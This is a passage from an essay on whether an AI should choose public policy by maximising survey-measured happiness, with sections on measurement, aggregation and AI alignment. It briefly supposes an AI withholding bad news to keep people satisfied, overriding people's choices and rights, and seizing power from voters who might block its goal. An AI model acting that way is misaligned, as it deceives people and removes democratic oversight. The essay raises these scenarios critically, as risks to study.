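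Albania says it will let an AI decide more, though only in one area. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. It had previously helped people use the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over deciding which companies win public contracts, and that this would free the process from corruption. If that happens, an AI will be making real government decisions, but the goal will be to keep contracts honest rather than to raise happiness. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Albanians who object to its decisions can still vote against him.

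## Whether survey answers measure what a government should aim at

Whether an AI advises, acts under a mandate or rules, its case for policy B is that B would produce 120,000 WELLBYs and policy A only 50,000. These totals are meaningful only if it makes sense to add survey answers together. Even then, they matter only to the extent that a government should be trying to produce satisfaction.

### Order and distance

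Some numbers, called ordinal, express only an order. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues) gives the example of ranking metal rods by how warm they feel. The fourth rod is warmer than the third, but the difference may be larger or smaller than the difference between the first and the second. Economists call numbers with equal steps cardinal. Degrees on a thermometer are cardinal, because the step from 10 to 11 is as large as the step from 20 to 21. Averaging makes sense for cardinal numbers, but the average of ordinal numbers depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

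Life satisfaction answers are presumably at least ordinal, since a person who moves from 6 to 7 feels better about life than before. WELLBYs also require two assumptions, stated by HM Treasury, that each one-point step represents the same change in life satisfaction and that each score means the same thing for everybody. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls these assumptions linearity and comparability. Comparability also requires a 7 to keep its meaning over time.

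If survey answers are not a linear measure of feelings, the policy with the higher average answer can have the lower average feeling. Suppose two people would both answer 5 under one policy, while under another, one would answer 2 and the other 9. The unequal policy has the higher average answer, 5.5 against 5. But if answers of 2, 5 and 9 stand for feelings of 2, 7 and 9, which are in the same order, the equal policy has the higher average feeling, 7 against 5.5.

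### Reversing a result by stretching the scale

Unless researchers make assumptions about how feelings are distributed, a survey can show that one group is happier on average than another only under very strict conditions. For instance, nobody in the happier group can give the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group can give the highest. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) tested nine well-known findings about happiness and found that none met these conditions.

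One of them came from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave families vouchers to leave poor neighbourhoods.

| Answer | Comparable people without a voucher | People who moved with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |

More of the movers than of the people who stayed chose the top answer, and fewer chose the bottom one, so the movers look happier no matter how the three answers are spaced. But "very happy" covers everyone from the cheerful to the ecstatic, and more of the people who stayed might be ecstatic.

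Bond and Lang first assumed that feelings in each group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On that assumption the movers had the higher mean, but feelings varied more among the people who stayed. Bond and Lang then replaced each feeling h with e^(ch), which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The new average is

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

A larger spread now raises the average, so with enough stretching the group whose happiness varies more has the higher average. Here a c of 1.33 was enough, and it left happiness less lopsided than American incomes. This could mean that moving helped most people, while a few who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods lost friendships they could not replace.

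Bond and Lang could reverse or eliminate nearly all the findings by stretching the happiness scale, without making happiness more skewed than wealth is in the United States. The exceptions were that disabled people are less happy than others and that married women are happier than unmarried women.

This proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are likely. Some people own thousands of times as much money as others, and feelings may not vary that widely. *A Happy Probability* (2024) therefore suggests asking how close the answers are to cardinal, rather than whether they are exactly cardinal.

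### How even the steps are

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do later. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital within the next year.

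In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and employment. The margins were often small. For moving house in Germany, for example, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the facts 8.9%.

The shape of the relationship matters more for adding up answers. It was close to a straight line, so each extra point of satisfaction reduced the chance of leaving by a similar amount. This suggests that a step near the bottom of the scale does not stand for far more feeling than a step near the top, though a curved link between feelings and behaviour could hide such a difference. These ratings also concerned parts of people's lives, not life as a whole.

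Pedersen and colleagues call Kaiser and Oswald's conclusion unwarranted, because a number can predict something without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records people have bought would predict arthritis, since the band's fans tend to be old, but it does not measure health. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because job dissatisfaction is a plausible cause of quitting, while buying records does not cause arthritis. Pedersen and colleagues are still right that good predictions do not establish that the steps on a survey scale are equal.

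Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people about the steps directly. In April 2026, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States answered the life satisfaction question and then placed the answers from 0 to 10 along a line, so that the distances matched what they had meant. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the ten gaps were:

C = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation possible

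C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. The average C was about 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur also compared people's ratings of their own height, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their actual height. This gave a C of 0.14.

They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If only the order of the answers counts, some way of spacing them would reverse the sign of each of about 60% of the estimates. When they allowed only spacing no more uneven than people's own on average, the share fell to about 25%, and it was close to zero among the statistically significant estimates that the papers relied on. So an AI system could rely on the surveys to tell whether unemployment makes people less satisfied.

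To choose between policies, however, the AI also needs estimates of how large the effects are, and these are much less certain. In American data, if the steps are equal, a typical person would need about $226,000 a year in extra income to make up for being unemployed. With a C of 0.2, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

Uneven steps could also reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the 200,000 people who would lose from B give answers in the lower half of the scale, the other 800,000 give answers in the upper half, and a point in the lower half stands for k times as much feeling. Measured in upper-half points, the totals are:

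A: 40,000 + 10,000k

B: 160,000 − 40,000k

If k is 1, these are the original 50,000 and 120,000. Once k is above 2.4, A is better. A scale with that bend has a C of about 0.14, which is less than the average in Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey. They could not establish which way the scale bends, and different people's bends may partly cancel out. It is also possible that the bend favours B. But an AI that imposed B would be relying on equal steps that nobody has been able to confirm. (Whether a gain should count for more when it goes to an unhappier person is a separate, moral question.)

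### One person's 7 and another's

Even if the steps on each person's happiness scale were equal in size, one person's steps might be larger than another's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found a way to measure this difference. They asked 3,358 people who do small paid tasks online to rate things that are the same for everybody, such as the darkness of a circle, from 0 to 100. People who give different numbers to the same circle are probably using the scale differently.

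Apart from random error, a simple formula described these differences well:

R = a + bS

S is the average person's answer and R is one person's answer. The shift, a, is high for people who tend to give high numbers, and the stretch, b, is high for people who use a lot of the scale. When a policy changes somebody's satisfaction, the shift cancels out because it is in the answers both before and after, but the stretch remains. Somebody with a b of 0.5 reports half as much change as the average person would, so an AI that adds up changes would count that person's gains and losses at half their value.

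Correcting for these differences in scale use barely altered how life satisfaction varied with people's age, income and other characteristics, though it altered several results for anxiety. It had a larger effect on estimates of inequality. When Benjamin and colleagues also allowed for random error, the estimated variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half. An AI could ask everybody questions like these, but the correction would still be incomplete. Only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics, and a correction based on few questions is unreliable for any single person.

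Some people also use only a few prominent answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. Ignoring this habit makes education and income look less beneficial than they are, so an AI that learned from uncorrected answers would tend to undervalue schools. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing also warns that questions which prompt negative thoughts can bias the answers that follow.

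Better surveys and statistics can reduce all these errors. They cannot show that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like while they believe their experiences are real. He gave three reasons not to plug in. People want a real life, they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person. If these are good reasons, a life can feel perfect and still lack something important.

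In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested a fairer version of Layard and De Neve's question about leaving the machine for a cell. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine and could now return to their real lives, but told them nothing about those lives. Nearly half chose to stay, so some of people's reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life they already have. But slightly more than half would have given up everything they knew to live in reality, which is hard to explain if only experiences matter to people.

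Nozick's objection still applies when survey respondents judge their lives by their own standards, though a defender of life satisfaction might say that this avoids it. Somebody who cares about real friendship would give a low score to a life of imaginary friends only if they knew the friends were imaginary. In the machine they would not know, so they would answer 9 or 10.

The same problem arises without a machine. Suppose a pension fund has lost most of its money and its members don't know. They are as satisfied as before, though they would judge their lives differently if they saw the accounts. An AI that aimed only to maximize satisfaction would tell them if knowing helped them prepare, but if nothing could be done, it would have a reason to withhold the news for as long as possible. Tampering with the survey would be a further problem, but the AI would not need to do that.

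### Getting used to hardship

The economist Amartya Sen objects that people who have been deprived for a long time, and have no hope of a better life, may stop wanting one and learn to be satisfied with very little, because constant longing would be unbearable. Philosophers call wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most neglected people in Indian society, and Sen did not believe they were so much healthier than the widowers.

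Sen concludes that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, eat properly and move about freely. Somebody then has to decide which abilities count, and people who favor measuring life satisfaction object to leaving that to experts. Sen's argument is also a problem for defenders of the referendum, since people who have stopped hoping for a better life may not vote for one. But voters can hear arguments and change their minds about what to hope for, while an AI that treats contented answers as proof that people are doing well has no reason to start that discussion.

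People adapt only partly to some changes in their lives. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes a study by Oswald and Powdthavee that followed people who became disabled. Their average satisfaction recovered almost fully within two years of a moderate disability, but only partly after a severe one. People adapt faster to a rise in income. After about a year, at least two-thirds of the gain in satisfaction has worn off because they have come to expect more.

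Some of this recovery may be a change in how people answer. Bond and Lang studied Britons who became disabled, using a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7. They again assumed that feelings follow a bell curve, and estimated how good a person had to feel to choose each answer. On their underlying scale of feeling, which is separate from the survey's scale, people had to reach 7.73 to choose 7 over 6 in years when they were not disabled, but only 6.74 in years when they were. So disabled people may report more satisfaction than others who feel the same, and studies may exaggerate how far they recover.

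This could greatly change what an AI does. Suppose an accident permanently disables somebody who has 30 years left to live. If their satisfaction falls by one point for all 30 years, the loss is 30 WELLBYs, or £390,000 at HM Treasury's price without discounting. If their answers return to normal after two years, the loss is at most 2 WELLBYs, or £26,000, and the AI would spend far less on preventing such accidents.

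If people have only changed how they answer, the £26,000 figure is wrong. If they feel as satisfied as before, the right figure is harder to determine, because they may be content and still wish they could walk. A government could count only how they feel now, or it could also count what they have lost.

An AI could not choose a rule by finding which one makes people happiest, because it would already need a rule to find that out. Maximising happiness cannot settle Frey and Stutzer's examples of car accidents and taxes either.

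A utilitarian can reply that only feelings count, so a person who has fully adapted has no continuing loss. That claim comes from a moral theory, and survey data could not confirm it. Frey and Stutzer want society to decide whether feelings are all that count through its political institutions. Under delegation, the region could write its answer into the AI's mandate, while under AI rule the AI or its makers would choose the answer.

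### Choosing to be less happy

People sometimes choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports this in an experiment on hypothetical choices, which Frijters and colleagues describe. The 2,699 participants were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, adults across the United States questioned by telephone, and students at Cornell University.

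In one scenario, people chose between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6 hours of sleep. Other scenarios involved different trade-offs. On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The other 17% of choices leaned in particular directions, such as towards the higher income, so they were not just random mistakes. Purpose, control, social status and the happiness of one's family helped explain what people chose, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

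An AI that overrides people's choices in order to make them happier would therefore sometimes take away something they knowingly preferred. But the study does not show that this is what happened in the region's referendum. Suppose everyone there believed the AI's prediction, and 17% of each group voted against their own expected satisfaction. B's share of the vote would have been

0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17 ≈ 70%

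and B would have won easily. So either many voters did not know or believe the prediction, or far more than 17% wanted something other than their own satisfaction. The second explanation is possible, because the study was mostly about people's own lives, and B would also make 200,000 neighbours less satisfied.

A defender of the AI can also say that some of these choices don't count against maximising happiness. Someone who gives up a pleasant job for their family is less happy, but the family is happier, and the AI counts the family's happiness too. Someone who works long hours for status may gain it at the expense of colleagues, which leaves total happiness no higher. Choices made for purpose or control are harder to explain this way.

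The defender might call the remaining cases mistakes. *Happiness and public policy* opposes maximising happiness, but it accepts that what people choose can differ systematically from what satisfies them, as it may for smokers who want to quit, and that surveys can help to find such cases. The hypothetical choices in the study may also contain errors, since people are not very good at predicting how they will feel. However, UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are instead misinterpreting what people want. A person who says that a job will make them less happy and takes it anyway has at least not overlooked the loss of happiness.

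The defender's best answer is to change the measure. If people care about purpose and control as well as satisfaction, the AI could ask about all of them and maximise a combined score. That score would need a weight for purpose relative to satisfaction, and the obvious way to estimate it is to observe what people choose when they cannot have both. But an AI that learned its goal from people's choices would need a reason to dismiss their choice of A, such as evidence that they choose worse in referendums than in the choices it learned from.

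## Whether a gain in total happiness can justify losses to some

Even if the survey scores are sound and satisfaction is what a government should aim at, Policy B would make 200,000 people less satisfied so that 800,000 could be more satisfied. Adding up the scores favours the policy, because the gains come to 160,000 WELLBYs and the losses to 40,000. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters could still doubt that adding is the right way to combine it. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone but never justified summing. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification in the 1950s.

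### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance. It makes three assumptions:

1. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse for society obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability.
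2. The ranking of lotteries for each person obeys the same theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for society. (This is a version of the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

It follows that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum:

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

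Here u₁ is the outcome's utility for the first person and a₁ is a positive weight.

A case with two people shows why the assumptions support adding up people's utilities. Suppose for now that each person's utility is their satisfaction score. A coin toss will put one of them at 8 and the other at 2, so each has an expected score of 5. The alternative is a certain 4.9 for both. The toss is better for each person, so by the third assumption it is better for society. But someone who values equality may think that 4.9 for both is better than either result of the toss. By the first assumption, 4.9 for both would then have to be better than the toss. Anyone who keeps this preference for equality therefore has to give up one of the assumptions, although each looks modest.

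Some people reject one of these assumptions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the first. If two people need something that only one can have, and either result would be equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

The theorem also does not specify the weights. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether they rest on facts or on value judgments depends on how much is known about the individuals. To support equal weights, Harsanyi argued separately that an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society would want average utility to be as high as possible.

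### Utilities and survey scores

Amartya Sen doubted that the aggregation theorem has much to do with utilitarianism, and complained that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The theorem's utilities are numbers that describe how people rank gambles, and the proof does not show that these numbers measure how well off people are.

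Suppose low satisfaction is so bad that an even chance of scoring 8 or 2 on a satisfaction survey is only as good for a person as a certain 4.5. The person's utility could then be the square root of the score, since the average of √8 and √2 is √4.5. If this is true of everyone and each person counts equally, Harsanyi's theorem implies that we should rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots. That sum is 4.24 for two people at 8 and 2, and 4.47 for two people at 5 and 5, so the equal outcome is better. An AI that added up the survey scores would rank the two outcomes equally, because both total 10.

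Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by its total. If that ranking can be extended to lotteries while still obeying Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare numbers must also work as utilities for gambles. Anyone else who accepts the conditions must then use a weighted sum of the same numbers, though the weights may be unequal. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory, so he was free to use gambles to give it one.

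Neither defence shows that an AI should add up life satisfaction. Someone who prefers a certain 4.9 on the survey's 0 to 10 scale to an even chance of 8 or 2, which averages 5, is not using it as a utility scale. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a powerful AI should aim for, uses the theorem to argue against adding a term for equality to the AI's goal. But an AI that added up the square roots of people's scores would prefer two people at 5 to one at 8 and one at 2, without any such term. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mongin (1994) quotes with approval, thought that the theorem could not establish a moral theory but could help people understand utilitarianism.

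### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to adding up happiness across people, arguing that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one large person. Someone who sits through an hour of painful dental work to avoid months of toothache has made a good trade, because the same person suffers and benefits. Under B, the 200,000 suffer and other people benefit. Adding up the scores ignores this difference, which philosophers call the separateness of persons.

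A total also doesn't show how happiness is distributed. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of someone whose disability makes them get less enjoyment than others from the same income. A government that maximised total enjoyment would give this person less money than everyone else, though many people would think the disability was a reason to give them more.

A utilitarian can reply that the 800,000 are separate persons too. If the region keeps A, each of them is 0.15 points worse off than under B, and nobody compensates them either. Every choice leaves somebody worse off than they might have been, so the separateness of persons does not by itself favour A.

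The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests comparing people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. Someone in the minority would be 0.25 points worse off under B than under A, while someone in the majority would be 0.15 points worse off under A than under B. The largest complaint is against B, so this method favors A. But it would still favor A if 8 million people stood to gain from B instead of 800,000. In its simplest form, it would even allow a million people to lose 0.24 points each to spare one person a loss of 0.25.

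### How much a loss should count

A compromise is to keep adding but give losses extra weight. If each point lost counts w times as much as each point gained, B is worth

160,000 − 40,000w

and A is still worth 50,000, since nobody loses under it. The two policies tie when w is 2.75.

Another option, which philosophers call prioritarianism, is to give extra weight to the gains and losses of unhappy people. If the 200,000 are unhappier than the others and their points count k times as much, A becomes better once k is above 2.4. This threshold is lower than 2.75 because k also increases the value of what these people gain under A. The arithmetic is the same as for a satisfaction scale with uneven steps, but here k is how much more a feeling matters when an unhappy person has it.

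| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50,000 | 120,000 | B |
| Losses count double | 50,000 | 80,000 | B |
| Losses count triple | 50,000 | 40,000 | A |
| The 200,000 are unhappier and their points count double | 60,000 | 80,000 | B |
| The 200,000 are unhappier and their points count triple | 70,000 | 40,000 | A |

Rawls's principle looks only at the worst-off. Rawls judged who is worst off by resources such as income and rights, but someone could apply the principle to satisfaction instead. If the unhappiest people are all among the 200,000, it favours A, and if they are all among the 800,000, it favours B. (A single formula, the power mean, can produce a whole range of rules between the plain average and this one.)

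More survey data could show who the unhappiest people are, but not whether w should be 2 or 3. Choosing w is a moral decision, and an AI that uses the plain sum has already made it by setting w to 1. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, also suggests working out which weights would justify the policies a society actually adopts. These weights show whose interests the people in power represent. If the 200,000 were the region's poorest residents, choosing B would show that a point of their satisfaction counted for less than 2.4 times as much as anyone else's.

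Someone also has to decide whose happiness to count. The example includes only adults. Suppose the region also has 250,000 children, who would each lose 0.3 points under B and be unaffected by A. Counting them would reduce B's total by 75,000 WELLBYs to 45,000, and A would then have the higher total without any special weights.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even a very intelligent AI could not work all this out for itself, even by studying people's moral views. Its designers must first decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. The AI could later propose changes to these rules, but it would judge those changes by the rules it started with, just as American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

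Legislators could write into an AI's mandate how much weight to give people's losses, but if the AI chose policies that people did not select, its designers would choose that weight, perhaps without noticing. Kasy thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over what AI systems maximise, partly because almost any decision such a system makes will create losers as well as winners.

### What votes leave out

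Majorities also impose losses, and a vote, unlike a happiness sum, does not measure how large those losses are. Sen adds that voting gives no weight to people who stay at home, and that a judgment about a society's welfare should not ignore people just because they are less assertive.

Votes can also fail to produce a clear answer. If three people vote on how to divide £90, two of them can reject an equal split and take £45 each. The third can then win over one of the two by offering them £60 and keeping £30. Whatever division they choose, two of them can vote for another that gives them both more. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen points out that this problem disappears if the rule can also compare how well off different people are, which an AI could do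 if it had comparable happiness scores.

But voters do not have to vote selfishly. In the region, B would have won four to one if everyone had voted for their own satisfaction. A won, so the referendum spared the minority a loss that choosing by total satisfaction would have imposed on it. According to Sen, no famine has ever occurred in an independent democratic country. Famines usually starve only part of a population, so fear of starving themselves cannot explain why most voters would punish a government that allowed one. People who care strongly about an issue can also campaign, or support another group's cause in return for help with their own.

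These are rough ways of registering how strongly people are affected, and a small or unpopular group may not be able to use them. A happiness sum would at least count the group's losses, but it would also count other people's dislike of the group.

### The liberal paradox

Most liberals think some decisions belong to the individual, no matter how many other people object. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with giving people what they all prefer.

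The example involves a prude, a "lewd" man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

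1. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only the prude's wishes should count. So nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, only the lewd man's wishes should count. So the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. So by the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it.

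Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, and there is no best one.

The two rights need not concern the same book. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the general proof, which includes a case with four outcomes, w, x, y and z. The first person has the right to decide between x and y, and the second between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights place x above y and z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so the ranking is again circular.

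One way to resolve the conflict is for someone to waive a right. If both men insist on their rights, the lewd man reads the book, which is the prude's worst outcome. Both men would be happier if the prude agreed to read it instead, but that decision would have to be his. If an AI waived the right for him because it calculated that he would be better off, it would take away the freedom that the right protects.

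Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) that knowing how strongly people feel, and being able to compare this between people, would solve the paradox of social choice. Sen accepts this for Arrow's theorem but not for the liberal paradox. In Sen's example, the prude has a right not to read the book even if the lewd man would enjoy the prude's reading it more than the prude would dislike it.

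Happiness scores make the disagreement easy to see. Suppose the two men's satisfaction follows their preferences:

| | Prude | Lewd man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 6.8 | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| Lewd man reads it | 6.5 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Nobody reads it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

An AI that maximised total happiness could find a best outcome and so remove the contradiction, but it would do so by giving up the men's rights. It would make the prude read the book, or take the book away from both men if reading it would leave the prude at 6.55 instead of 6.8. It would never let each man decide for himself, because the lewd man would then read the book, and both men are happier if the prude reads it.

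The more people a policy benefits, the more harm to a minority their combined gain could outweigh. Suppose a religious ceremony raises the life satisfaction of each of its 500 followers by one point for a year, but annoys a million other people, who each lose 0.001 points. The followers gain 500 WELLBYs and everyone else loses 1,000, so an AI that maximized the total would ban the ceremony.

The paradox does not always carry over, because a person's preference can go unmet without making them less happy. The prude may object on principle to what the lewd man reads and then forget about it. If the prude's satisfaction doesn't change, the AI has no reason to interfere. This gives private life some protection, but only as long as other people don't mind enough to affect their scores.

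Mill would have ruled out such interference. According to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), he distinguished people's interests from their preferences and thought that everyone should be free to do as they please unless they damage other people's interests. Annoyance at a ceremony would not count as such damage. But a life satisfaction survey records only one number per person. The AI would have to estimate how much of that number came from disapproving of their neighbours, and somebody would have to decide when disapproval becomes a real injury.

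### Fixed limits and extra weight

If the problem is that a large enough sum can outweigh anything, certain rights could be made exempt from the calculation. The AI would maximise happiness but could never ban a religion, imprison innocent people or make anyone read a book. This resolves the cases of the ceremony and the prude. It may not protect the 200,000, because people have no general right to stay as satisfied as they are. A right could stop B from lowering their satisfaction by closing their churches, but probably not by sending more traffic past their houses.

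A stricter limit would forbid the AI from making anyone less satisfied than they are now. That would rule out B and allow A. But it would also block a useful reform if even one person lost a little from it, such as a landlord whose tenants got better legal protection. Since nearly every policy makes somebody worse off, the AI could hardly do anything.

Extra weight for the worst-off has the opposite weakness, because it never rules anything out. Even if their points count ten times as much, a gain of 0.001 points for each of 10,001 better-off people outweighs the loss of a whole point by one badly-off person. It also protects unhappy people, who may not be the people who lose. If the 200,000 are the happiest people in the region, the extra weight strengthens the case for B. A prioritarian would consider that the right result, but it does not answer Rawls's complaint that B takes from some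 people to benefit others.

Compensation might answer it. Raising the 200,000 from a loss of 0.2 points each to the gain of 0.05 they would have had under A takes 50,000 WELLBYs. If the 800,000 could hand these over, they would have 110,000 left, or about 0.14 points each, which is still more than they would gain under A. Satisfaction can't be transferred directly, so the compensation would have to be money or services. The majority would still do better than under A as long as they lost less than 2.4 points for each point the minority gained. An AI that is competent at designing policies should be able to look for a version of B like this. If one exists, it is hard to see what could justify imposing the version without compensation.

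### Whether the AI should have one exact goal

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues that results like the liberal paradox are a reason not to give a powerful AI a single exact objective. Its main examples come from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unattractive conclusions. One is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

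Most of these conclusions involve populations of different sizes, so they do not affect the choice between A and B. They would affect the choices of an AI that governed the region for decades, because housing and childcare policies change how many children people have. Eckersley also expects similar conflicts between goals such as wellbeing, freedom and fairness.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to respond by choosing which principle to give up while people disagree so much about the choice. He would rather make the AI uncertain, either by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or by assigning probabilities to different complete rankings.

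Eckersley proves that both methods have limits. When principles form a circle, as the three steps about the book do, an AI that leaves outcomes unranked has to leave at least two of the comparisons open. If it left only one open, the others would settle it. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three steps, so if an AI uses probabilities instead, its probabilities of violating each step must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more.

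In the region's case, an AI might be unsure how much losses should count. Suppose it thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5. B is better if w is below 2.75, which has a probability of about 44%. Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the AI takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise asks for human supervision. If the required margin were 20 percentage points, the AI would ask, because neither option leads by that much.

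However, the AI's designers choose the range. If they had set it from 1 to 3, the probability that B is better would be about 88%, and the AI would go ahead. Uncertainty therefore makes the AI more cautious only if they take a wide enough range of moral views seriously.

An AI that left some options unranked could still decide the many cases that are clear. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the suffering of all the other Romans, whatever the exact figures. Without knowing w, an AI could rank a policy that benefited everyone above one that benefited nobody. It would leave policies like B unranked, because their ranking depends on how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

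Eckersley also offers two unproved conjectures about power. The first is that a powerful AI that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in its way. The second is that an AI that is uncertain about its goal will do so only if those people threaten a wide range of goals. An AI that was certain about the happiness total would have an obvious reason to take power from voters who might choose A, and doubts about w would weaken that reason. But the AI might still expect control of the region's taxes to be useful whatever w turned out to be.

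## Whether an AI could learn which policies raise happiness

Even if a region settled what to measure, whose scores to count and how heavily to weigh losses, its AI would still have to predict the effects of policy B. The totals of 50,000 and 120,000 WELLBYs are predictions. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) worked out how accurate such predictions must be to guarantee that an AI will choose well.

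Berdoz and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists, point out that the small group of representatives who set taxes and spending in a parliament cannot absorb all the economic data or the wishes of millions of people. An AI might manage this, but they think a society should trust it only if people can verify its goals in advance and understand reasonably well what its actions will do.

### Government as a planning problem

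In the model, a state is a full description of society at one moment, including every person and their surroundings. An action is a decision that people have left to the AI, such as what tax rate to set. The AI has a world model, which takes a state and an action and estimates the probability of each possible next state. If each step lasts a year, the AI observes the current state, acts, and observes the resulting state a year later before acting again.

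Each person has some level of satisfaction in each state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer combine these levels with the power mean:

W = [(u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n]^(1/q)

Here u₁ is the first person's satisfaction, n is the number of people, and q determines how much extra weight low scores get.

| q | Two people at 8 and 2 | Two people at 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
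| −1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| −∞ (only the least happy person counts) | 2 | 5 |

Setting q to 0.5 ranks outcomes in the same way as adding up the square roots of people's scores.

The choice of q is partly moral, but it also depends on what the survey can measure. If a one-point change means the same for everybody but researchers cannot compare people's levels, only the plain average works. If they can tell who is better off but not by how much, they can use only the extremes, such as Rawls's principle, which counts the least happy person alone. Values of q between the average and Rawls's principle require more information than either, because they need a scale with a true zero, on which it makes sense to call one person twice as satisfied as another. It is doubtful that life satisfaction has such a scale. Rawls's principle also has a practical problem, because a sample of 10,000 of the region's million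 adults would have a 99% chance of missing the unhappiest one.

As in Layard and De Neve's formula, the AI then adds up discounted welfare over time:

W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

W₁ is welfare after the first action, and γ is one minus the yearly discount. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an AI aligned if it always takes the actions that maximize the expected value of this sum. The definition does not mention what people voted for. If B does lead to a higher sum than A, an AI that respected the referendum would count as misaligned.

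### How accurate the predictions must be

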